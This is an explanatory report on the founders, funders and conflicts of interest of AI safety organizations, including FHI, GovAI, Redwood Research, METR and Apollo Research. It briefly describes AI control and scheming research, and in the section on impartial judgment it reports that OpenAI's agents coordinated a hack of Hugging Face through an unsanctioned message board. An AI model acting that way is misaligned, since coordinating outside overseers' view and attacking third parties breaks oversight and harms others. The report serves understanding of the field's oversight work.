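# Who founded and first funded AI safety nonprofits and evaluation organizations

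## What AI safety organizations do and the four networks behind them

AI safety nonprofits work mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, some advise governments, and some train newcomers to the field. Evaluation organizations are outside groups that test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Many are nonprofits, though some are companies.

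In a typical evaluation, a developer gives outside testers access to a model, sometimes before its release. The testers set it tasks, such as fixing software or doing a piece of research on its own, and record how much it can do. They may also test whether it misbehaves when doing so would help it reach a goal. Their report can help the developer choose safeguards, and it gives outsiders some basis for judging the developer.

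Eight organizations give a fair idea of the range:

- Redwood Research designs ways to monitor and restrain AI models that should still work if a model is trying to get around them, an area it calls "AI control".
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical work on explaining how neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, produce their behavior, with the aim of keeping future systems in line with human interests.
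- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which began as ARC's evaluation team, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether they might take actions that no human intended.
- Apollo Research, on its *About* page, gives its subject as "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it.
- FAR AI, which dates its own founding to 2022 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, does technical research on making AI systems safe and robust, and tests models for developers before release.
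- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, does research, builds up the supply of safety researchers and argues for safety standards.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and trains people for that work.
- Epoch AI gathers data on computing power, spending and test scores to track how fast AI is advancing.

### The four networks

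Four networks have supplied the field with founders, staff and money: effective altruist, rationalist, academic and industry.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and the outlook to utilitarian moral philosophy. When effective altruists evaluate a grant, they ask what would have happened without it. If ten teams are already pursuing an idea, paying for an eleventh may achieve little.

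The rationalist community grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Rationalists treat good reasoning as a skill to practice. They like quantitative argument and think people should follow it even to unwelcome conclusions. Many early members came from transhumanism, a movement whose supporters look forward to technology carrying people beyond present human limits.

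The academic network consists of universities, including their institutes, professors and doctoral programs. The industry network consists of AI companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with their investors and current and former employees. The effective altruist and rationalist networks are harder to define because nobody keeps a list of their members, whereas university posts and company jobs leave a record.

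One person's career can span several of these networks, as Andrew Critch's does. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, worked as a research fellow at MIRI, and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training charity. He also traded for the financial firm Jane Street and did AI research at a Berkeley center. According to his biography at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he also established that grant program, with support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

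### From MIRI to the departures of 2021

MIRI came first, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Campos and Schiff credit Yudkowsky alone with founding it, but the *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. The institute originally meant to build a powerful AI, and its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its staff later came to think that a machine far more capable than humans could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005, though the filings kept the old wording through 2006. The institute took its present name in 2013.

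The other early center was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival. The Oxford Martin School, which provided the initial funding, gives that year in *The Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute's own *FHI Final Report* gives the same year and an initial term of three years. Campos and Schiff incorrectly put the founding in 2003. They also date Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013 in their text, but correctly to 2014 in their reference list. Their account of who influenced whom does not depend on either date, but their other dates need checking against a second source.

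In these years the field depended on a small circle of private donors, with Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel prominent among them. It also had ties to industry almost from the start. Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. The introduction helped to finance a company whose stated mission was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across cognitive work, although MIRI was a charity worried about such machines.

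Effective altruism arrived in the early 2010s. Its ideas spread among rationalists, and the *Timeline of AI safety* dates the strengthening of ties between the two groups to 2013. Campos and Schiff see a change in methods as well as people. FHI and MIRI had worked mainly on ideas, while the effective altruists sought influence in companies and government and cultivated large donors to fund that work.

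In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had co-founded. Musk also helped to start OpenAI, then entirely a nonprofit, with Sam Altman, Thiel and others. OpenAI's backers jointly pledged $1 billion at its launch, though Campos and Schiff write that Musk donated that sum himself. The gift and the pledge were both far larger than any earlier funding in the field.

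The people who gained influence after 2015 were also more hopeful than MIRI. Campos and Schiff name three of them: the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. MIRI's staff thought that making a highly capable AI safe was extremely difficult and that its abilities might leap ahead. The newer group thought the technical problems were easier to solve and expected progress to be gradual. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can learn from today's models and correct mistakes as they go, so it makes sense to work close to the companies that have the best ones. A sudden leap could leave little time to learn anything.

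Open Philanthropy's AI program backed the hopeful view financially, though it also continued to support MIRI and FHI. Campos and Schiff date the program's start to 2016, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists AI safety as becoming a focus area that year. Coefficient Giving (2025), as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, dates its work in the field from 2015. Both dates can be right if some funding came before the formal program. By 2023, its total funding had reached $330 million, and it had become the field's main grantmaker.

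Its 2017 grants included $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI. The OpenAI grant is still controversial. Critics say it helped OpenAI grow and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply, with an argument common among effective altruists, that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. They add that the grant may have given the funder some influence over how much attention OpenAI paid to safety. The dispute can't be settled because it depends on what would have happened without the grant.

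Amodei and Christiano both attended the founding dinner of OpenAI, and each led the company's safety team for a time. After 2020, Amodei left to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Christiano left to start ARC. Redwood Research expanded in 2021. Tallinn's giving rose that year to between $15 million and $20 million, mostly because of a pledge he made in 2020 and a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

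### Grantmakers and legal forms

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving. By the time of the name change, they had given over $4 billion with its help, much of it to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. In 2024 it also directed more than $100 million from other donors.

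SFF collects applications, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and the donors then pay. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, all from Tallinn. It expects its main 2026 round to distribute $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second donor for many of the grants. Epoch AI is due $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz, while METR's and GovAI's grants come from Tallinn alone. Whether SFF and Coefficient Giving are wholly separate sources of money therefore depends on who paid for the particular grant.

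A smaller program, the Long-Term Future Fund, opened in 2017 as part of the Effective Altruism Funds and by 2020 was giving increasingly to individuals.

New projects often have no legal existence of their own. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that lends such a project its legal status, runs its payroll and receives grants on its behalf. Without a sponsor, a new team can be ineligible for grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, accepts nonprofit applicants only if they have charity status or a host or sponsor that has it. Some teams later leave their sponsor and become separate organizations, called spin-outs. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Rethink Priorities as the charity receiving the grant for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A year later, the recipient was the institute's own corporation.

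A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC because it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could serve. It raised money from investors and reserved board seats for independent directors with a mandate to put the mission first. SFF's 2026 list also includes $315,000 in philanthropic funding for the new company's work on scheming and governance.

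### Shared origins and impartial judgment

The origins of these organizations matter because evaluators judge companies as well as publish research. In August 2026, two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A METR employee and a Redwood employee also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving agents. In September, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a company's employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in its development. Most readers cannot repeat these investigations and tests, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who did them.

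Two critics, Campos and Schiff, relay the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who likened the field to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. They think such ties may make the field's core organizations reluctant to fund work that AI company leaders would find hostile. "The potential for conflicts of interest is real," they write. Campos is also part of the field, as the founder of SaferAI, a nonprofit for which SFF recommended $311,000 in 2025. Their criticism concerns incentives, though, and they do not cite any evaluation that was more lenient because the testers and the company had friends in common.

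A shared origin might also lead evaluators to overestimate some risks. Some researchers in AI ethics, a field that deals more with discrimination and privacy, think talk of extinction is overblown and distracts from harms that AI already causes. In their view, evaluators from one community may share its fears and look for the wrong things, even if they are strict with the companies.

Defenders point to the organizations' safeguards and conduct. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which did not come out of the EA or rationalist networks. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. But it accepts substantial free access to AI companies' models, without which much of its testing would be expensive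 or impossible. Redwood advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has done joint research with Anthropic, yet its staff have publicly criticized OpenAI for weak points in its monitoring and a lack of transparency. Campos and Schiff themselves acknowledge that close ties can bring benefits, as when almost every head of a leading AI company signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

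Part of the disagreement is about what could impair judgment. METR can turn down a company's money, but no funding rule addresses old friendships, former employers or shared views of which dangers matter most. People who know the field well disagree on whether those should count as conflicts of interest at all.

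## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the groups that came out of it

Many people in AI safety once worked at FHI, which Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until Oxford closed it in 2024. University institutes like FHI can produce independent organizations in stages. The institute hires people whose subject has no department and gives them an academic title and like-minded colleagues. Their work attracts grants. Eventually a team may have more money and bigger plans than the university's rules allow, which gives it a reason to leave.

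### Founder and funders

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future there. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Bostrom heard of the plan through another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and took his case to the university's development office. In 2005, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it funded FHI, covering a few salaries during the institute's first term.

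Bostrom began with three salaried researchers. One was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who stayed until the institute closed and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In it, he recalls that faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and expected candidates whose work they could recognize as academic. Unrestricted money was short, so researchers also took on less relevant projects "just to pay the bills".

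By Sandberg's figures, 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which channeled Martin's money. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20% each. These shares add up to 100% but leave out the institute's EU research money and the $1.8 million its researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so they are incomplete. Still, they show that FHI's early support came mostly from outside the circle of donors who funded MIRI. Martin's first grant also came six years before effective altruism was named.

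Open Philanthropy later became FHI's most important funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff, who could set up their own teams with wide autonomy. But much of the 2018 grant went unspent because new hires had to go through the faculty, which had few administrators to handle them and later froze hiring.

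Oxford's employment rules also affected who stayed. Dismissing someone was nearly impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. The rest had to find or create another job within a few years, regardless of how well the institute was getting on with the university. In 2018 FHI added scholarships for Oxford doctoral students and a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute.

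### Ties to MIRI and to effective altruism

According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky corresponded as members of the Extropians, an online transhumanist group. In November 2006 FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias, which LessWrong grew out of. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote a book chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011 to work on technical AI safety, later wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and two others on "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. Yudkowsky had no university post, and working with Bostrom brought his ideas into academic publishing. MIRI and FHI were connected by friendship and joint work, and neither Sandberg nor Ough describes MIRI as a funder of FHI.

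Effective altruism had even closer ties to FHI, because one of its founders, the computer scientist turned philosopher Toby Ord, was among Bostrom's early hires there. In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and together they founded Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their income to charities they consider effective. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main charity in Oxford, later ran a joint policy group called the Global Priorities Project. Effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with human extinction, and under their influence FHI began choosing research topics based partly on where its work would make the most difference.

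In 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. The building's planners wanted people from the different organizations to meet over lunch. The organizations still worked under different rules, and university regulations barred FHI's staff from using the nap room.

### How GovAI left the university

GovAI began as a research group on the global politics of AI, which Allan Dafoe, a Yale professor who studied great-power politics, started at Yale in 2016. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became a center in 2018. GovAI now dates its founding to the Yale group, though it has also given 2018 as the year. Ben Garfinkel, who later took over from Dafoe, was a founding member of the Yale group, so part of the team was in place before the Oxford program began.

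The group was based at Oxford, where Dafoe became an associate professor and senior research fellow. His program started in the same year as Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI and grew into the institute's largest team, though Sandberg does not say how much of the grant went to the program. In the annual report for 2020, GovAI still praised Oxford as "a rich intellectual environment" and described growing links with its politics and computer science departments.

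The following year DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said that he could not hold both posts, and that the group could remain an Oxford center only if he did. So the team decided to become a nonprofit. It had already considered setting one up, because administration would take much less effort outside the university and most of its members worked elsewhere.

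Sandberg instead writes that GovAI left to escape "bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administrators, and does not mention DeepMind. GovAI's account is better evidence of what prompted the departure, because it dates from the time and describes a specific decision. But it may understate the friction, since several of the people due to join the new organization were FHI staff who still needed the university's approval to take part, which gave GovAI a reason to be tactful. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a refusal to allow a joint appointment is itself a university restriction.

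GovAI relaunched on October 29, 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor while the team set up its own organization, which is now a tax-exempt charity in the United States. GovAI thanked three funders: Open Philanthropy (FHI's largest donor), Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Emerging Risk Research. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists funding by July 2022 of nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Some of that money may have come before GovAI left the university. GovAI kept its offices in Trajan House after it left.

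Garfinkel became acting director while still heading FHI's AI governance team. Dafoe became president and advised the organization from DeepMind, where he led a team on long-term strategy and governance. Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux did much of the transition work and became heads of policy, strategy and operations.

GovAI's first advisory board had five members: Dafoe and Ord from FHI, Ajeya Cotra from Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board. These advisers had ties to GovAI's former host, its largest funder and two of the companies whose regulation it might study.

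A reader of the announcement immediately asked how a group co-led by an employee of DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, could do impartial research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision concerned, and that it was aiming for a board with no majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. It published a conflict-of-interest policy when it relaunched. Withdrawal works well for something like a ranking of AI companies, the example GovAI gave, but it helps less with choosing research topics, where a leader's influence is harder to isolate.

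### Other organizations that FHI's people started or joined

GovAI is the only clear spin-out among the AI organizations that Sandberg and Ough connect with FHI. Its team left together and kept its name, director and research program. In the table below, the entries for the Cambridge center and the AI Objectives Institute are based on Sandberg's account, and those for AI Impacts, Armstrong's company, Forethought and the Mimir Center are based on Ough's book. The entry for the Cooperative AI Foundation is based on the Longterm Wiki's summary of Dafoe's homepage.

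| Organization | Person and role | Relation to FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Allan Dafoe, founder and first director | Spin-out in 2021 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, founding executive director | Separate university institute, started in 2012 with help from Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator |
| AI Objectives Institute | Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, founders | Side project of a research associate and a staff member |
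| AI Impacts | Katja Grace, who began the project with Owain Evans and others | Research project that became an organization |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Allan Dafoe, co-founder and trustee | Separate venture |
| Aligned AI, a company | Stuart Armstrong, co-founder and chief mathematician | Former employee's later venture |
| Forethought, Oxford | Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, researchers | Nonprofit that former staff joined |
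| Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm | Anders Sandberg, researcher | New institute that a former employee joined |

AI Impacts is the hardest of these groups to classify. It collects evidence and expert opinion about how AI will develop, and Ough traces it to work that Grace did with Evans and others at FHI. Sandberg discusses Grace's surveys of AI researchers as part of the institute's work but does not describe AI Impacts as a spin-out. A shared research project is weaker evidence that one organization came out of another than a team moving between them.

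Forethought, which studies the transition to AI systems far more capable than people, also has mixed origins. One of its staff, MacAskill, came from a neighboring Oxford institute. Many other former FHI staff joined existing organizations rather than founding new ones. Jan Leike, for example, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

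### The closure in 2024

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

Staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy. One administrator coined a unit, "the Oxford", for the 308 emails needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran a Covid-19 forecasting project there, told Ough that a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Former staff Ough interviewed believed the faculty had designed the freezes to stifle their work.

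The reasons for the freeze are known mainly from people who opposed it, because the university has said much less. Cherwell, the student newspaper, quoted a spokesperson on the university's "difficult decision", and the Oxford Times received a statement about considering "the best structures" for research. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. When Ough sent detailed questions, Oxford replied with its general statement, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined an interview.

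Even so, some of those people partly blamed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in those relations. Its staff also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy for FHI, which they say was badly received.

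Bostrom's reputation became another problem. In January 2023 he published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university denied that the email played any part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email came to light.

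Comparisons with other Oxford groups offer limited evidence about why FHI closed. Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, where MacAskill worked, had survived in the same faculty with more conventional academic research. Open Philanthropy gave it grants totaling £2.4 million, some through the university and some through an outside charity. But the Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason in its closing notice, so its earlier survival is now weak evidence that FHI caused its own troubles. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff, which makes it unlikely that the faculty objected to the subject itself.

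The limits on hiring and fundraising explain much of FHI's decline. FHI relied on short contracts, so it shrank quickly when it couldn't replace the people who left, and by June 2022 its staff was back to its 2017 size. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of senior researchers and the younger group. The limits explain less about why the new organizations formed. The Cambridge center opened eight years before the freeze, and GovAI's move followed a job offer from DeepMind, although the freeze may have made staying at Oxford less attractive.

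Senior staff discussed having the whole institute leave the university, as Dafoe's team had done, but they were reluctant because they valued the association with Oxford. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or moving to the physics faculty. None of these plans had succeeded by the time the university closed the institute.

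## Redwood Research and its ties to MIRI and Open Philanthropy

Redwood Research started in Berkeley, California, in mid-2021 and has never been part of a university. Its founders already knew people in effective altruism and AI safety who could offer advice, recruits and money, and nearly all of the money came from Open Philanthropy. This makes Redwood the clearest example of an organization that formed within one funder's network.

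Redwood grew out of an earlier project that Buck Shlegeris and some colleagues dropped to run AI safety experiments, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood had about six staff at first. They first tried to train a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. Redwood then studied the inner workings of neural networks, an area called interpretability, before it turned to AI control.

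### The founders and the first board

Redwood's first leaders were Nate Thomas, the chief executive; Shlegeris, the chief technology officer; and Bill Zito, the chief operating officer, who also worked as a software engineer. Thomas has degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science. His Redwood Research biography, *Nate Thomas*, lists publications on quantum gravity and on using machine learning to predict the structure of biological molecules.

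According to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, Shlegeris had a computer science degree and had worked for some years as a software engineer, and he came to Redwood from MIRI. At MIRI he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment. By his account, MIRI had more or less given up on the main line of research he had been working on there.

In an online question-and-answer session that Redwood Research held in October 2021, Shlegeris said that through his years of outreach for MIRI he had met many people who might join Redwood or advise it. His personal website, *Buck Shlegeris*, listed "effective altruism movement building" as part of his work, and he helped manage the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund while he was at Redwood.

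MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, endorsed Redwood when it launched, but Redwood's research was influenced more by Paul Christiano, who belonged to the more hopeful group that gained influence after 2015. Redwood focused on "prosaic" alignment, making AI safe assuming that developers will build it with methods much like today's.

In the October 2021 session, Redwood Research described itself as a "longtermist" organization. Longtermists think that people who may live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. Because there could be so many future people, longtermists give high priority to protecting the distant future, above all by preventing human extinction. Redwood's leaders also wanted to do valuable work that "wouldn't have happened elsewhere", the test that effective altruists apply to grants. Open Philanthropy shared this outlook. In an early version of its grant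 page, on the Good Ventures website, it described the purpose of Redwood's research as improving "the long-run future".

Redwood's first board had three members: Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. A nonprofit's board normally appoints the chief executive and oversees the budget, so a leader of Redwood's main funder had one of three votes on how it was run. Thomas was supervising his own organization. Christiano ran a separate nonprofit, ARC, and had proposed one of Redwood's first projects.

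Redwood's staff said in 2021 that they most often sought research advice from Christiano and from Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra.

Open Philanthropy names Nick Beckstead, not Karnofsky, as the investigator for the first grants, although Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead. A defender of Redwood later argued that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. The defender noted that investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were criticized after its collapse for not having had board seats.

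Karnofsky seems to have been willing to criticize Redwood. Its first paper made its results sound better than they were, and Shlegeris remembers Karnofsky's objections as the most helpful the paper received. Redwood then published a correction and apologized. This is some evidence that Karnofsky scrutinized Redwood's work as a board member, but it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy would have given strangers as much money on the same terms.

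The field's small size explains some of the overlap. In October 2021, Redwood's staff estimated that only about 100 people worldwide were working on AI alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe. A funder looking for a knowledgeable board member or adviser would have had trouble finding one with no connection to the people it funded.

### The grants

Published totals for Redwood's early funding differ mainly because they stop at different dates. These are the grants through 2023:

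| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021, in four grants | $9.42 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By July 2022 | About $1.27 million |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2022, to cover 18 months | $10.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $5.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's grants from 2021 and 2022 total $20.12 million, which matches the $20 million that Redwood's critics cited in early 2023. SFF's money brought the total at that point to about $21.4 million, 94% of it from Open Philanthropy. The $10 million "first grant" that the critics described in 2021 was the four smaller grants, rounded up. The early version of the page on the Good Ventures site lists only two grants, totaling $8.79 million, so Open Philanthropy presumably added the other $630,000 later. The FTX Future Fund also awarded Redwood $6.6 million but never paid it.

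Redwood planned to use its money to double its technical staff every six months, and by mid-2022 it had about 20 people, many of them interns. In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris calls the plan "foolish" in hindsight. The two explain that funding seemed plentiful, effective altruism was becoming more popular, and talented people wanted to enter the field. Redwood was also competing with Anthropic for recruits, and Shlegeris regrets that its leaders felt they had to project strength.

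### Constellation

The critics estimated that about a third of the $21 million paid for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran in Berkeley. Redwood wrote in an early hiring notice that it created Constellation to encourage "knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations". People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. It was a sizable operation for a new research group. The same notice advertised for researchers, an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef.

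FHI's staff had shared a building in Oxford with related charities. Redwood's tenants at Constellation included its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which paid Redwood for the space its staff used in addition to making donations.

This arrangement made it easy for Open Philanthropy to follow Redwood's work. Its staff could ask about projects in person and learn about failures that never made it into a report. The critics argued that because Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans through the board and the office, Redwood had less reason to publish work that outsiders could judge. Much of Redwood's research did go unpublished, though another reason was that Redwood intended many early experiments mainly to guide its own next steps.

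Constellation also helped other organizations get started. A member of ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, wrote in 2023 that using Constellation's office had saved the team from finding its own. The writer, who admitted to not being impartial about Redwood, added that its training programs and applicant pool had been the team's largest single source of hires, providing three employees and two people on trial. The programs included a three-week machine-learning bootcamp for about 40 people. Constellation now supports research on AI safety and policy, with Thomas as its chief executive.

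### The 2023 critique and the replies

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group that included one senior and one junior AI safety researcher opened a series called *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* with a long post about Redwood. They thought it would be "professionally unwise" to sign their names, which is understandable in a field where a few people fund, host and hire many of the others. But anonymity also kept readers from checking what the critics stood to gain, and the critics warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. Before publishing, they showed Redwood a draft and accepted some corrections.

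They objected to the size of Open Philanthropy's early grants, writing that Redwood had little record at the time beyond its founders' reputations. One commenter compared Redwood with technology startups, which typically raise about $2 million for their first year or two and about $10 million for the next stage. By that standard, Redwood received second-stage money at the outset. The commenter acknowledged that a philanthropic funder might reasonably take bigger risks than investors do.

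The critics also thought that Redwood had produced too little for the money. They said it had received 3.5 times as much funding as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley that received about $3 million a year, and did not believe Redwood's output was 3.5 times as good. The 3.5 figure appears to include the money for Constellation. By the critics' own figures, Redwood's operations alone received $14 million over two years, or about 2.3 times the center's funding.

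The critics also compared what they considered Redwood's best papers with strong work by students and independent researchers. Neel Nanda, who had written one of the non-Redwood papers, called the comparison "somewhat unfair". The critics had picked the best examples from a whole field, a hard standard for any single organization to meet.

Thomas agreed that output was too low and blamed Redwood's structure and management. He pointed out that about a third of the funding had gone to Constellation, and said that most of Redwood's expected value lay in becoming more productive later. One reader noted that his reply did not address the points about senior staff and conflicts of interest.

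The critics' post began with the complaint that Redwood had too few experienced machine-learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered equivalent to a newly finished doctorate. They linked this gap to the failure of Redwood's first project, arguing that specialists had spent almost a decade on similar problems without success and could have warned the team. Several commenters thought that four years at a leading company was worth more than a doctorate. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but was too slow to notice that its methods weren't working. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, which led some of the critics to raise their opinion of Shlegeris.

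Redwood's leaders had considered the issue before, arguing in October 2021 that their projects did not depend on having the very best machine-learning researchers. They also tried to recruit experienced people. Shlegeris recalls serious talks with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind, and believes that either would have helped a great deal. This counts against the critics' impression that Redwood was not trying to fill the gap, but the critics seem to have been largely right that the gap existed. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood in late 2021, now attributes many of its mistakes in interpretability to "just generically not being very good researchers".

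The critics also wrote that Redwood hired "almost exclusively" from effective altruism. They gave no count of staff, so the claim is an informed impression, though it fits what Shlegeris had said about finding recruits through his contacts. But Redwood had not intended to hire only from the movement. In 2021 its staff wrote that "almost all the talent" was outside effective altruism and that they wanted to offer salaries that would attract it. They were unsure what share of the technical staff needed to care about existential risk, and could imagine it being as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

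The post also relayed complaints from current and former staff about burnout and abrupt dismissals. Redwood disputed the critics' claim that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority, but in the comments two former workers described bad experiences. One, whose contract had ended with an automated email, later blamed poor communication after speaking with Shlegeris.

Much of the remaining argument was about how Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the money. The critics wanted it to support more academic labs and other nonprofits. Nanda doubted that Redwood's grants had reduced funding for them, because Open Philanthropy had more money than it could readily spend and too little staff time to assess grants. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had taken up some of that staff time. He was glad Redwood existed, but thought Open Philanthropy had an "anti-academia bias" and had failed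 to fund some researchers who were obvious choices.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that Steinhardt had sent a list of such academics in late 2022. The grantmaker was then busy with applicants who had lost funding in the FTX collapse, and conceded that Open Philanthropy should have contacted at least a few of the people on the list sooner, though no one had decided to turn them down. Redwood's leaders did not have to wait for an introduction, because they had a board member from Open Philanthropy and shared an office with its staff.

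## Former AI company researchers who founded nonprofits

Researchers who leave an AI company to found a nonprofit usually have a stronger track record than Redwood's founders did. They have worked on some of the most capable models, which helps them recruit staff and persuade donors. Former colleagues can introduce them to the people who decide on access to unreleased models. They also know how a company tests its products, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Some may have saved enough from company salaries and shares to work for a while without a grant.

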